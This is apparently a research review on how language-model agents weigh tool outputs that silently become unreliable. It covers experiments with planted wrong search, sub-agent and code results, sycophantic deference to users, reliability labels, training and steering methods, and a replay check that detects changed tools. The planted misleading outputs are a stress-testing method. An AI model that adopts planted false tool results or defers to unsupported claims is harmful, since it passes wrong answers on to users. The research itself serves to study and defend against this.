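The policy also suits this test unusually well because the working tools never failed, so a single failure proved that something had changed. An agent that followed the policy with a tool that is right 95% of the time would abandon it about once every twenty calls, even if its reliability hadn't changed. In the earlier model of a tool with two hidden states, one error raises the probability that the tool has broken only to 0.18.

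The test's main limitation is that, although the changes in reliability were unannounced, the unreliable tools failed visibly, so an agent never had to judge whether a plausible answer was wrong. The building firm's frozen price database would never trigger a rule to switch after failure, because it always returns a price. Calling several groups, as GPT-5.5 did, might not help either. If two stale price tools return 89 euros for the drill and the only current one returns 99, the majority answer is wrong.

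### A teammate that starts making mistakes

Few experiments combine plausible wrong outputs with a change partway through. Yang and colleagues planted errors from the first call, while Zhang and colleagues had one condition in which the tool changed, but from misleading to accurate. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) is the closest match, although the source that changes is a teammate and not a tool.

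In Chen's game, four agents each solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits a password made up of all four answers. Agents can see who endorses each answer but not the answer itself. An agent can spend one coin to open a teammate's puzzle and solve it as a check. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is dangerous too. The model under test played three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth. The agents carried forward a summary of past games, and Chen compared their checking with that of the same model without memory.

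When a teammate was always right, the more capable models soon checked much less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game without memory to 1.3 with it, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, still made almost six checks per game.

In one version, the scripted teammate was right for three games, wrong for two and then right for the remaining six. Nobody told the agents about the errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2 when the teammate was always right. These averages exclude the two games with errors but include the three before them, so they probably understate the reaction. Both agents noticed the errors, but they still checked the teammate far less than they would have checked a stranger.

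Two errors in a row also had a stronger effect than two errors spread apart. After adjacent errors, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate, compared with 24% when three correct games separated the errors. Spreading checks evenly over the four puzzles would give 25%. An agent that allows for hidden changes should also respond more strongly to adjacent errors. In the two-state model, two errors in a row raise the probability of the bad state to 0.69, while the same errors with three correct results between them raise it to about 0.34. Chen instead takes the difference as a departure from what an agent that counts evidence would do, because the number of errors is the same and the spread version includes a more recent one.

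However, the models may have been too slow to treat the teammate as reliable again. Six correct results after the two errors would bring that 0.69 down to about 0.05. At that point in Chen's game, 55% of Opus's checks were still on the teammate. This is suggestive at best, because that share could stay high even if Opus made fewer checks overall, and Chen ran only ten sequences of games per model and version.

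### Learning from noisy rewards

Ye's agents received clear feedback, and Chen's rarely did. Research on *bandit* problems covers the case in between, where feedback comes every time but is noisy. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of winning, such as slot machines. A language model playing such a game has to learn *in context*, from the history in its input, because its parameters stay fixed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that this history can mislead the model after a change and become useful again if the old situation returns. They also note that many evaluations measure average improvement or performance on new tasks, neither of which shows whether an agent can recover from a change.

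*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested recovery directly by having three models choose between two planets for 250 rounds. One planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds changed repeatedly, sometimes to 50% for both. The instructions warned the models that the better planet might change several times. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

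After a loss, people switched planets 50% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 between 21% and 24%, and DeepSeek V3.2 about 4%. A low rate of switching isn't necessarily a mistake. A player who is 95% sure of being on the better planet should still be about 83% sure after one loss. Three losses in a row, however, bring that to 23%. When the odds changed in a fixed order, Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the old planet for about seven more rounds after a reversal, compared with three for people, and DeepSeek for almost twenty. (DeepSeek's figure must include rounds after a further change, because the odds never stayed the same for more than 16 rounds.)

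Wang and colleagues warn that a good total score can hide this rigidity, but no model scored much above chance when the odds changed in a fixed order. Flipping a coin would win 125 rounds on average, because the two planets' chances always add up to 1. Gemini won 126 rounds, GPT-5.2 won 120 and DeepSeek won 84. The game's design partly explains these low scores, since the odds changed sooner once a player had found the better planet. The models did somewhat better when the odds changed in a random order, and Gemini won 136 rounds, about the same as the human reference of 137.

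The researchers also found that the models stuck to the old planet for longer in the random order, and suggest that models respond to unpredictability by holding on to their choice. Part of this effect may come from how the researchers counted stubborn choices. In the random order, the odds can go from favoring one planet to even and back to favoring the same planet. If a model then correctly stays on that planet, the paper's definition still counts its choices as stubborn. This would also help explain why the models appeared more stubborn while losing less. Still, not all of the rigidity comes from changing odds, because the same researchers reported it with constant odds in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026).

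Older studies also found both rigid and flexible models. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) reversed the odds after 20 rounds. The five lowest-scoring models failed to adapt, while most others followed a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) changed the rules of a game without warning halfway through a 20-trial episode. Even models that explored well struggled to find a new strategy, but some succeeded with extra help in the prompt, much as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did with Ye's policy.

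Models adapt fastest when they can infer from one error what else has changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which the correct responses to all the stimuli reversed together. In sessions where the models had learned this structure, their accuracy dropped to almost zero on the first trial after a reversal and returned to about 80% on the next. People recovered to over 90%. In other sessions, both models and people relearned the responses gradually. Ye's tools had a similar structure: if one tool failed, all five in its group were down. An agent that hasn't learned this will try the other four first, as MiMo seems to have done.

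This rigidity is not built into transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) proved in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can learn to limit *dynamic regret*, the reward a player loses compared with always choosing the option that is best at that moment. The loss stays roughly proportional to √(JT), where T is the number of rounds and J is the number of stretches between changes. If J stays the same, four times as many rounds only double the loss. A method that assumes constant odds can lose a fixed amount per round forever. The proof requires enough suitable training data from an algorithm that already handles change well, so it shows what training could achieve, not what commercial models do.

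### When the agent knows how things can change

An agent may adapt badly because it doesn't know how often a tool's reliability changes, or because it draws the wrong conclusions from what it knows. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) removes the first problem by stating the rules for these changes in the prompt. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or buy a backup. Since the rules and costs are known, Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every step.

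In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. The partner is either good at X (90% success rate) or bad at it (30%), and has a 0.7 probability of starting out good. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or bad with equal probability. Nobody can see whether this has happened. Failure on the last job results in a loss of 12, and a backup that guarantees success on that job costs 3.5.

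If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises to 0.875, and the possible reset then lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The last job will therefore succeed with probability 0.735. Delegating it has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so the model should not buy the backup. If the first job fails, the same calculation gives a success probability of 0.51 and an expected loss of 5.88, so the model should buy it. The result of the Y job does not affect the decision in either case.

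| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Needless tests bought, out of 32 | Worthwhile tests skipped, out of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

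GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no mistakes, so a strong model can correctly weigh evidence from before a possible change if it knows how likely the change was. The operator of a tool that changes silently can't state that likelihood with any precision.

The other models often bought tests that weren't worth the price. The two right-hand columns of the table cover scenarios in which a model could test one of two contributors before one of them might be replaced. In 17 of the 32 scenarios where testing was a mistake, no available test could have reduced later costs. Sonnet 5 still bought a test in 15 of those 17. Of the 108 needless tests, 107 were of the contributor who was going to stay. That choice makes some sense, because what the model learns about that contributor remains true, but in these cases the information cost more than it saved. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for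 a test that reduced later losses by 0.046.

Some models also neglected information they could get from ordinary work without paying for an audit. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more up front but revealed more about the partner. For example, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both cost slightly less in the first round (1.837 against 1.860), but success showed only that at least one route was good. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, and lowered the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 chose the informative action in 1 of the 15 scenarios and Haiku 4.5 in none, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in all of them. Yet in seven related scenarios where a paid audit offered the same kind of information, Sonnet bought the audit every time, so it seems to have valued information mainly when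 the prompt labeled it as a check.

An agent can also react to evidence in the right direction and still decide badly. In 36 pairs of histories, Sonnet 5 changed its decision exactly when it should have, but both decisions were optimal in only 31 pairs. When a partner working under a basic contract did well, Sonnet moved to a more expensive performance contract. When the partner failed, it paid for a guaranteed result, although the performance contract would have been best.

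If such errors came from miscalculated probabilities, supplying the correct ones should fix them. Chu and Huang tested this in 24 scenarios by adding to every decision request the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given the rules and the evidence so far. Across the seven models, 396 pairs of valid decisions had the same history with and without these probabilities. Adding them corrected 18 decisions and introduced 10 errors. Haiku corrected six decisions but made five new errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no mistakes in these scenarios, made one. Qwen improved most, from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20, but six of its eight corrected decisions replaced answers in an unusable format. Most decisions were already right without the probabilities, which limited how much they could help. The requests also didn't include expected costs, so the models still had to work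 out what each action would cost over the remaining rounds.

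## Does it help to tell an agent how reliable a tool is?

An operator who suspects that a tool has become less reliable can say so in the agent's prompt. The message can be a general warning ("this source is untrusted"), a number ("right 60% of the time"), a category ("reliability: low") or an instruction, such as to check each output another way. Only the number translates directly into a Bayesian weight, so it allows the strictest test of how well models use such messages.

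### A stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues gave two small models four-option exam questions together with the answer of "an independent predictor". They told the models how often the predictor was right, from 0% to 100%, and that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. For each question and stated accuracy, they sampled 200 answers and measured how far the prediction moved the log-odds of the predicted option. Because the prompt describes the predictor's errors exactly, the correct shift is log(3r/(1 − r)), where r is the stated accuracy.

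| Stated accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

The correct shift rises by 5.89 as the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models moved toward the predictor's answer even when the prompt described it as no better than guessing, or as always wrong. By the same formula, Gemma treated every predictor as if it were right 60–73% of the time. Qwen's shift was almost exactly correct at 95%, but if that predictor's accuracy had dropped to 25% and the prompt had given the new figure, Qwen would still have treated it as if it were right 83% of the time.

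Both models moved away from an answer when the prompt said in words that it was wrong. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So the models seem to have trouble specifically with treating a low percentage as evidence against an answer.

A general warning also had a clear effect. Guo and colleagues put a suggested answer in a passage supposedly retrieved from a question-and-answer page. Some prompts added that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. This warning reduced the models' shift toward the answer by 1.0 to 2.0, more than the whole range from 5% to 95% did in Gemma, but a shift of 1.0 to 2.1 remained. Even when the prompt attributed the answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models moved toward it by about 0.44.

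One possible cause is training that rewards a model for following suggestions. Guo and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that this could happen. They taught a tiny transformer to respond correctly to two sources, one of them uninformative, and then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards it clearly followed the uninformative source too. They don't claim to have shown that Qwen and Gemma became this way for the same reason.

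The models in the study have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of reasoned answers per question from a large model would have cost too much. Large models may do much better.

### What larger models do with a credible source

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong option was the answer. When they attributed the claim to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy rose.

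A model can reasonably follow a claim that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the answer a source suggests 0.05. If the source's errors are evenly spread, its claim has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 at an accuracy of 20%, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. The model should switch only if the ratio exceeds 18 (0.9/0.05), so it should keep its answer at 20% and 50% and switch at 90%.

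This is encouraging, but the test is weaker than Guo and colleagues'. Qwen 3.5 2B would probably pass it too, since its shift also rose with the stated accuracy. A model whose adoption rate rises with the stated accuracy is using the number in the right direction, but it may still give the source the wrong weight. Shao and colleagues' test with copied reports is better evidence that strong models can do the calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect on that test when given exact reliabilities.

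Models also rely much more on some sources than others by default. In another condition, the model had to call a tool named "lookup_answer", which returned the wrong option. The prompt gave no accuracy for this tool, yet it was among the most persuasive sources in the study. For most models, the answer was nearly as persuasive when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. The word "lookup" seems to act as a reliability label, so any label an operator adds has to compete with it.

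### Resisting bad claims and accepting good corrections

A model that gives less weight to unsupported claims may also reject good corrections. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had first answered wrongly, and had a user or a credible source (such as a textbook, an expert or a tool) suggest the correct answer. With these questions added, half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions from users and 98% of those from credible sources.

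Opus adopted fewer of the wrong suggestions, but that alone doesn't make it the safer model. In this test, a model that adopted every suggestion and a model that adopted none would both end up right on half the questions. Which behavior is better in practice depends on how often the source is right. With a sound textbook or database, an agent like Sonnet 5 would do much better than one like Opus. Neither model distinguished very sharply between the two kinds of source, although the gap was wider for Sonnet (20 points) than for Opus (6 points).

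System prompts that told models to resist the user's opinions had the same side effect. Although the prompts mentioned only the user, they also made models less willing to accept claims from credible sources. This decline was closely correlated with the decline in yielding to the user (0.87 in the four commercial models). In Llama 3.1 8B, one such prompt reduced the share of answers that changed under a user's influence from 57% to 22%. It also cut the model's score on ordinary exam questions that contained no user opinion from 57% to 36%.

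Deferring to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources may be hard to separate because the same parameters apparently help with both. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 of Llama's parameters that supported deference to users. The model then deferred to users less, and its general abilities stayed about the same. But when a reliable source suggested the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.9 instead of 6.1. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B but could not run this experiment on the commercial models.

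### Labels on search results

Yang and colleagues tested labels on six of the models from their study of search, sub-agents and code. They attached a label to every search result for the 418 search questions with plausible wrong answers. In one version, they also told the agent in the prompt to consider the label when choosing its answer.

| Label on each result | Adoption rate with the instruction | Adoption rate without it |
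| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 75.4% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Source: X | 71.1% | 74.9% |

Without the instruction, no label made a statistically significant difference. If an operator adds a reliability field to a tool's output but doesn't mention it in the prompt, the field will probably have almost no effect.

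With the instruction, agents adopted fewer wrong answers under nearly every label, but part of this drop did not depend on which label they saw. GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from 81% to between 67% and 75% under every label, including "high", so the instruction alone probably made it more careful. Comparing the labels with each other is therefore more informative. On the same questions, agents adopted wrong answers 4.4 percentage points more often under "high" than under "low", and all six models showed a difference in that direction. The difference between the numeric labels 0.95 and 0.10 was 2.3 points and was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Categories therefore worked slightly better than numbers, though they contain less information.

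Without searching, the six models answer about 53% of such questions correctly, and they normally give up two-thirds of those correct answers when the search results are wrong. If the "low" label had led them to keep all of those answers, as it should have, the adoption rate would have fallen by about 35 points. The actual drop was a small fraction of that.

The agents' behavior is partly defensible, because a bare reliability number doesn't show how a source errs. If wrong sites gave random answers from a thousand possibilities, even a site with a reliability of 0.10 would multiply the odds of its answer by 111, and agreement between two such sites would be very strong evidence. In the experiment, the false answers all came from one planted value, but the label didn't indicate this. A label such as "these results share one index, which may be out of date" would have been more informative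 than 0.10.

Yang and colleagues put these labels only on wrong outputs, so it is unknown whether a "low" label would also have made agents reject correct results, or whether it improves accuracy overall.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

The same study tested three instructions that describe a procedure but give no information about the tool. The first told agents to *compare* the output with what they know and base the answer on that comparison. The second told them to *verify* an output that conflicts with their knowledge by one different check, such as a search from a new angle or a calculation by another method. The third told them to *disclose* conflicting evidence to the user and explain which claim they chose. The table gives the accuracy when the outputs were correct and the adoption rate when they were wrong.

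| Tool | Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption rate | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption rate | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
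| Code executor | Adoption rate | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

For search, the compare instruction prevented the most wrong answers but also lost some right ones. On matched questions, it reduced adoption of wrong results by 5.3 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Even if every prevented error became a right answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than 38% of searches returned wrong results (3.3/(3.3 + 5.3)), an error rate few operators would tolerate.

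Almost all of that drop came from Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average of the other five models barely changed. This is probably because Qwen searched less often. In the runs with altered results, it normally received an altered result 90% of the time, but only 49% of the time with the compare instruction. It apparently answered from memory instead, and its answers from memory are right on only 42% of these questions.

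The verify instruction did not measurably reduce accuracy, presumably because it applies only when an agent already sees a conflict. Its benefit for search was small, but a second search in this test returned the same false answer, and an agent with access to an independent source might gain more. With the code executor, where an agent could do the sum itself, the verify instruction reduced GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60% to 31%. But GPT-5.4 mini improved much more with the compare instruction (from 49% to 24%) than with the verify instruction (to 41%). An operator can't assume that the best wording for one model will be the best for another, even within one family.

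The instruction to disclose did little to reduce adoption of the sub-agent's false claims, but adoption is a poor measure of disclosure, which is meant to warn the user. The instruction backfired in one case, where Muse Glimmer 30B carried 62% of the false claims into its summaries with it and 50% without it.

These effects are modest compared with the effect of Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failure, but Ye's agents could see when a tool had failed.

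### When experience contradicts the stated rate

Suppose the prompt gives a tool's accuracy as 95%, and then half of the next 16 checked outputs are wrong. The agent should lower its estimate, and by how much depends on how many observations the stated rate counts for. If it counts for 11, the new estimate is (11 × 0.95 + 16 × 0.5)/27, or 0.68. If it counts for 288, the estimate is still 0.93.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports those two values as the extremes among five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment used coins, but its structure also applies to tools. A source told the model a coin's probability of heads, then the model saw sixteen tosses that suggested a different probability and had to give the expected number of heads in the next hundred. A sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't revise the stated rate at all.

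The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers instead asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, which has the same correct answer, Llama did revise the stated rate, giving it the weight of 54 observations. In the other models, the stated rate carried between two-thirds and 97% less weight than under the original wording. So none of these models seems to store a fixed weight for what the prompt states.

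The prompt also included the source's past accuracy, either 95% or 55%. Only Qwen3 32B both gave the less accurate source less weight from the start and dropped its claim once the tosses contradicted it, as a Bayesian would.

The models held to a probability far more rigidly when the prompt told them to assume it than when the prompt reported it. Of the six models told to assume a probability, none revised it when asked about a hundred tosses, although four did when asked about the next toss. An operator who writes "treat this tool as 95% reliable" may therefore stop the agent from learning that the tool has changed. Writing "this tool was right 95% of the time in past checks" leaves the agent freer to revise its estimate when it sees new evidence.

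Giving the agent the counts, such as "right in 61 of 64 checks", may be better still, because they show how much evidence there is. But the models didn't reliably use this information either. Nine models of up to 397 billion parameters gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 observations, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Reasoning before answering did help. Three of the models then wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and they gave a summary of 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 observations. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave it a weight close to 64 observations, while GPT-6 Sol still gave the summary only 55–73% of the weight it gave the full record. The open models followed their written total even when they had miscounted, so an operator would do better to let ordinary software keep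 the tally and put the current total in the prompt.

### Labels need upkeep

If the building firm labels its price tool "reliability: high" and the database then freezes, the label stays the same and gives the agent one more reason to quote 89 euros. The operator can't correct the label until they detect the change, which takes about 49 checked outputs if errors rise from 5% to 20%. An operator who checks ten outputs a week will therefore leave the old label in place for about five weeks.

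Even an up-to-date reliability label of 0.92 for the whole tool would mislead an agent looking up copper pipe, for which the tool's reliability is 0.40.

Some labels can update automatically. If the tool returned the date on which it last copied each price from the supplier, an agent that knew how often prices change could work out that a price copied thirty days ago should get a weight of only about 0.40, even if nobody had noticed the freeze. This works only for tools whose data goes out of date, and the tool must return the date of the data, not the date of the call.

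Without such information, an operator might attach a warning to every tool. Suppose an agent rightly treats its tools as 95% reliable on four-option questions, and a general warning lowers the shift in log-odds by 1.5, about the middle of the range that Guo and colleagues measured. The agent then treats each tool as 81% reliable, so it keeps its own answers on questions where they are right 85% of the time. On those questions, the warning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points when the tool is sound and raises it by 60 points when the tool's reliability has silently fallen to 25%. If the agent uses all its tools equally often, the warning improves overall accuracy on these questions only if more than one tool in seven has broken in this way.

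## Can training or outside checks improve the weighting?

Besides using labels and instructions, which leave the agent's language model unchanged, a developer can train the model to handle wrong outputs better, and an operator can run checks outside the model. The training researchers have tried has helped little. Outside checks have helped more, but most of them miss a tool that returns plausible wrong answers every time.

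### Training on wrong search results

Yang and colleagues tried several common training methods on three open models, using search questions that did not appear in their test. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results, and a "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3 30B had resisted wrong results. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) shows the model two responses to the same input and makes the better one more likely. Here, the better response resisted a wrong search result. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt several times and training favors the answers with above-average rewards. They rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong.

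The table shows accuracy when search results were correct and the adoption rate when they were wrong. The lower rows give changes in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3 30B, accuracy | Qwen3 30B, adoption | GPT-OSS 20B, accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B, adoption | Gemma 4 31B, accuracy | Gemma 4 31B, adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 68.8% | 95.5% | 67.2% |
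| Fine-tuning | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Only DPO reduced adoption of wrong answers in all three models, and the drop was statistically significant only for Qwen, which still adopted 78% of them. Fine-tuning harmed GPT-OSS and Gemma most, perhaps because Qwen had written all the examples and the other two were learning another model's style.

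GRPO had the most sensible objective, since it rewarded right answers in both conditions. But a model trained with it learns only when its answers to the same prompt earn different rewards. If all four attempts give the planted answer, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This may have happened often, because the models initially adopted most of the wrong answers. The training sets were also tiny, with at most 904 prompts, so the results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

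*On-policy distillation* trains a student model on its own answers, using the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma 4 12B, with wrong search results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the training examples. When the model was given correct results, its accuracy fell from 93% to 72%, 73% and 59%, respectively. When it was given wrong results, it adopted them slightly more often, with the rate rising from 79% to between 81% and 82%.

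Accuracy probably fell because the trained models searched less and answered more often from memory, where the original model is right only 46% of the time. The model received the planted answer in 359 of 418 runs before training and in between 91 and 180 afterwards. When the trained models did receive a wrong answer, they adopted it about as often as before. The share of wrong results can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because even the 10% version lost 21 points. Every training example began after a search had already happened, so the student never practiced deciding to search.

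### Why bad tools may teach only distrust

Suppose an agent trains with two tools, and nothing in its input distinguishes them. One has a reliability of 0.95 and the other 0.40, each handles half of the questions, and the agent is right 70% of the time without them. Following every output gives an accuracy of 67.5%, while ignoring every output gives 70%, so training for accuracy will teach the agent to ignore both tools. Whenever it works with the good tool, its accuracy will then be 25 percentage points lower than if it followed that tool. The agent would learn to ignore tools even faster if it trained with only the bad one.

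The agent can do better if it sees evidence of whether its tool is good or bad. If it always knew, it would follow the good tool, ignore the bad one and be right 82.5% of the time. If it instead saw five checked outputs and followed the tool only when at least four were correct, it would be right 81% of the time.

Training a model to tell reliable tool outputs from unreliable ones requires tools of varying reliability and some visible sign of that reliability, such as a record of checks or the age of the data. It also requires examples in which the same output deserves different treatment. Yang and colleagues used GRPO with an even mix of right and wrong results, but the model could judge them only by their content, and many of the wrong ones were plausible.

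*StateAlign* (2026) uses such contrasts for a related problem. It builds pairs of situations that call for different actions, then compares how well the same reasoning and actions fit each one. In Qwen3 models of three sizes, this reduced tool hallucination more than rewarding task outcomes alone did. The method concerns the information and tools available at each step, and its success doesn't show that it would work for degraded tools.

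Developers could also train a model on correct Bayesian answers. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a paper on this idea by Qiu, Sha and colleagues, "Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models". For tools, developers could simulate thousands of histories of checked outputs, some with a silent change partway through, and calculate the right weight for each next output. Huang and colleagues successfully trained small models to discount repeated reports, which suggests that this is feasible, at least when the input contains the relevant facts.

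### Steering a model away from wrong outputs

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. Yang and colleagues measured how activations differed on average after wrong and correct code outputs in 200 arithmetic problems. They then added a multiple of that difference while the models worked on 100 other problems. The idea was to push a model into the state that usually follows a wrong output, in the hope that it would become more suspicious. Qwen3 30B gave these results:

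| Steering strength | Accuracy, correct outputs | Adoption, wrong outputs | Accuracy, wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

A mild push helped a little. With a full-strength push, the model adopted almost no wrong outputs, but it also gave almost no right answers, even when the tool worked. An operator who looked only at adoption would have chosen this setting, which was the worst. At the best setting, Qwen solved 29% of the problems when the tool's outputs were wrong, compared with about 66% of such problems with no tool. The limit of 300 tokens per turn may have left it too little room to redo the calculation.

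Steering worked differently in the other models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the mild push lowered adoption from 46% to 42% and barely changed accuracy. In Gemma 4 31B, it lowered accuracy when the tool's output was wrong from 17% to 7%, while a push of 0.5 in the opposite direction raised it to 36%. This suggests that the direction does not simply represent suspicion of the tool in Gemma.

### Training a model to state its confidence

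Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to report how likely their final answers were to be right. The reward depended on both the answer and the stated confidence.

A poorly designed calibration reward can lower accuracy. One simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is zero, so the reward does little to encourage right answers when confidence is low. Qwen2.5 3B became well calibrated under this rule, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary search training. Xuan and colleagues' reward instead gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, and uses confidence only to adjust the score within those ranges.

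With that reward, the model's accuracy was 46%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.30 instead of 0.53. On a set of questions unlike those in training, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19. In pairs of its answers to general-knowledge questions, one right and one wrong, the model was more confident in the right answer 70% of the time, up from 60%.

Xuan and colleagues used working tools in this training, so the model learned how often its answers turn out right when search works normally, not how much weight to give a tool. If the search tool later degraded silently, the model's stated confidence would probably stay too high unless the results began to look unusual. The confidence score could still help an operator choose which answers to check.

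### Replaying old queries

A check outside the model can detect a changed tool even when the model hasn't noticed the change. *ProbeID* describes one that works like a regression test in software. While the operator still trusts a tool, the system sends it up to 512 varied queries and records the answers. Later it resends some of the queries and compares the new answers with the old ones, ignoring items that always change, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, the system refuses the tool.

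To allow for chance, the system accepts an average mismatch of up to √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) above the tool's normal variation, where m is the number of queries and δ is the permitted error probability. For δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.24 with 32 queries and 0.06 with 512. A tool that normally gives identical answers could therefore change seven of 32 answers and still pass. Such a tool needs no margin, because one changed answer proves a change. With a single query, the margin exceeds 1, so the system can never refuse the tool. The researchers later added a sharper test that halved the number of queries needed.

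The researchers also replayed queries to 59 tools on 16 public servers over 77 days, and seven tools changed. Three were weather tools, whose data should change. A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted from a distance of 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although its version number stayed the same. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version, because a software library the servers depend on had reworded error messages. None of the seven changes shows that a tool became less accurate. A rule with at most 32 queries per tool refused only three of the seven tools, and three of the four it missed had a single recorded query.

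To test the system with an agent, the researchers replaced four servers with altered copies that returned some wrong values. An agent running Qwen2.5 32B then worked on 16 tasks:

| Check | Calls that returned wrong values | Tasks affected | Test queries sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
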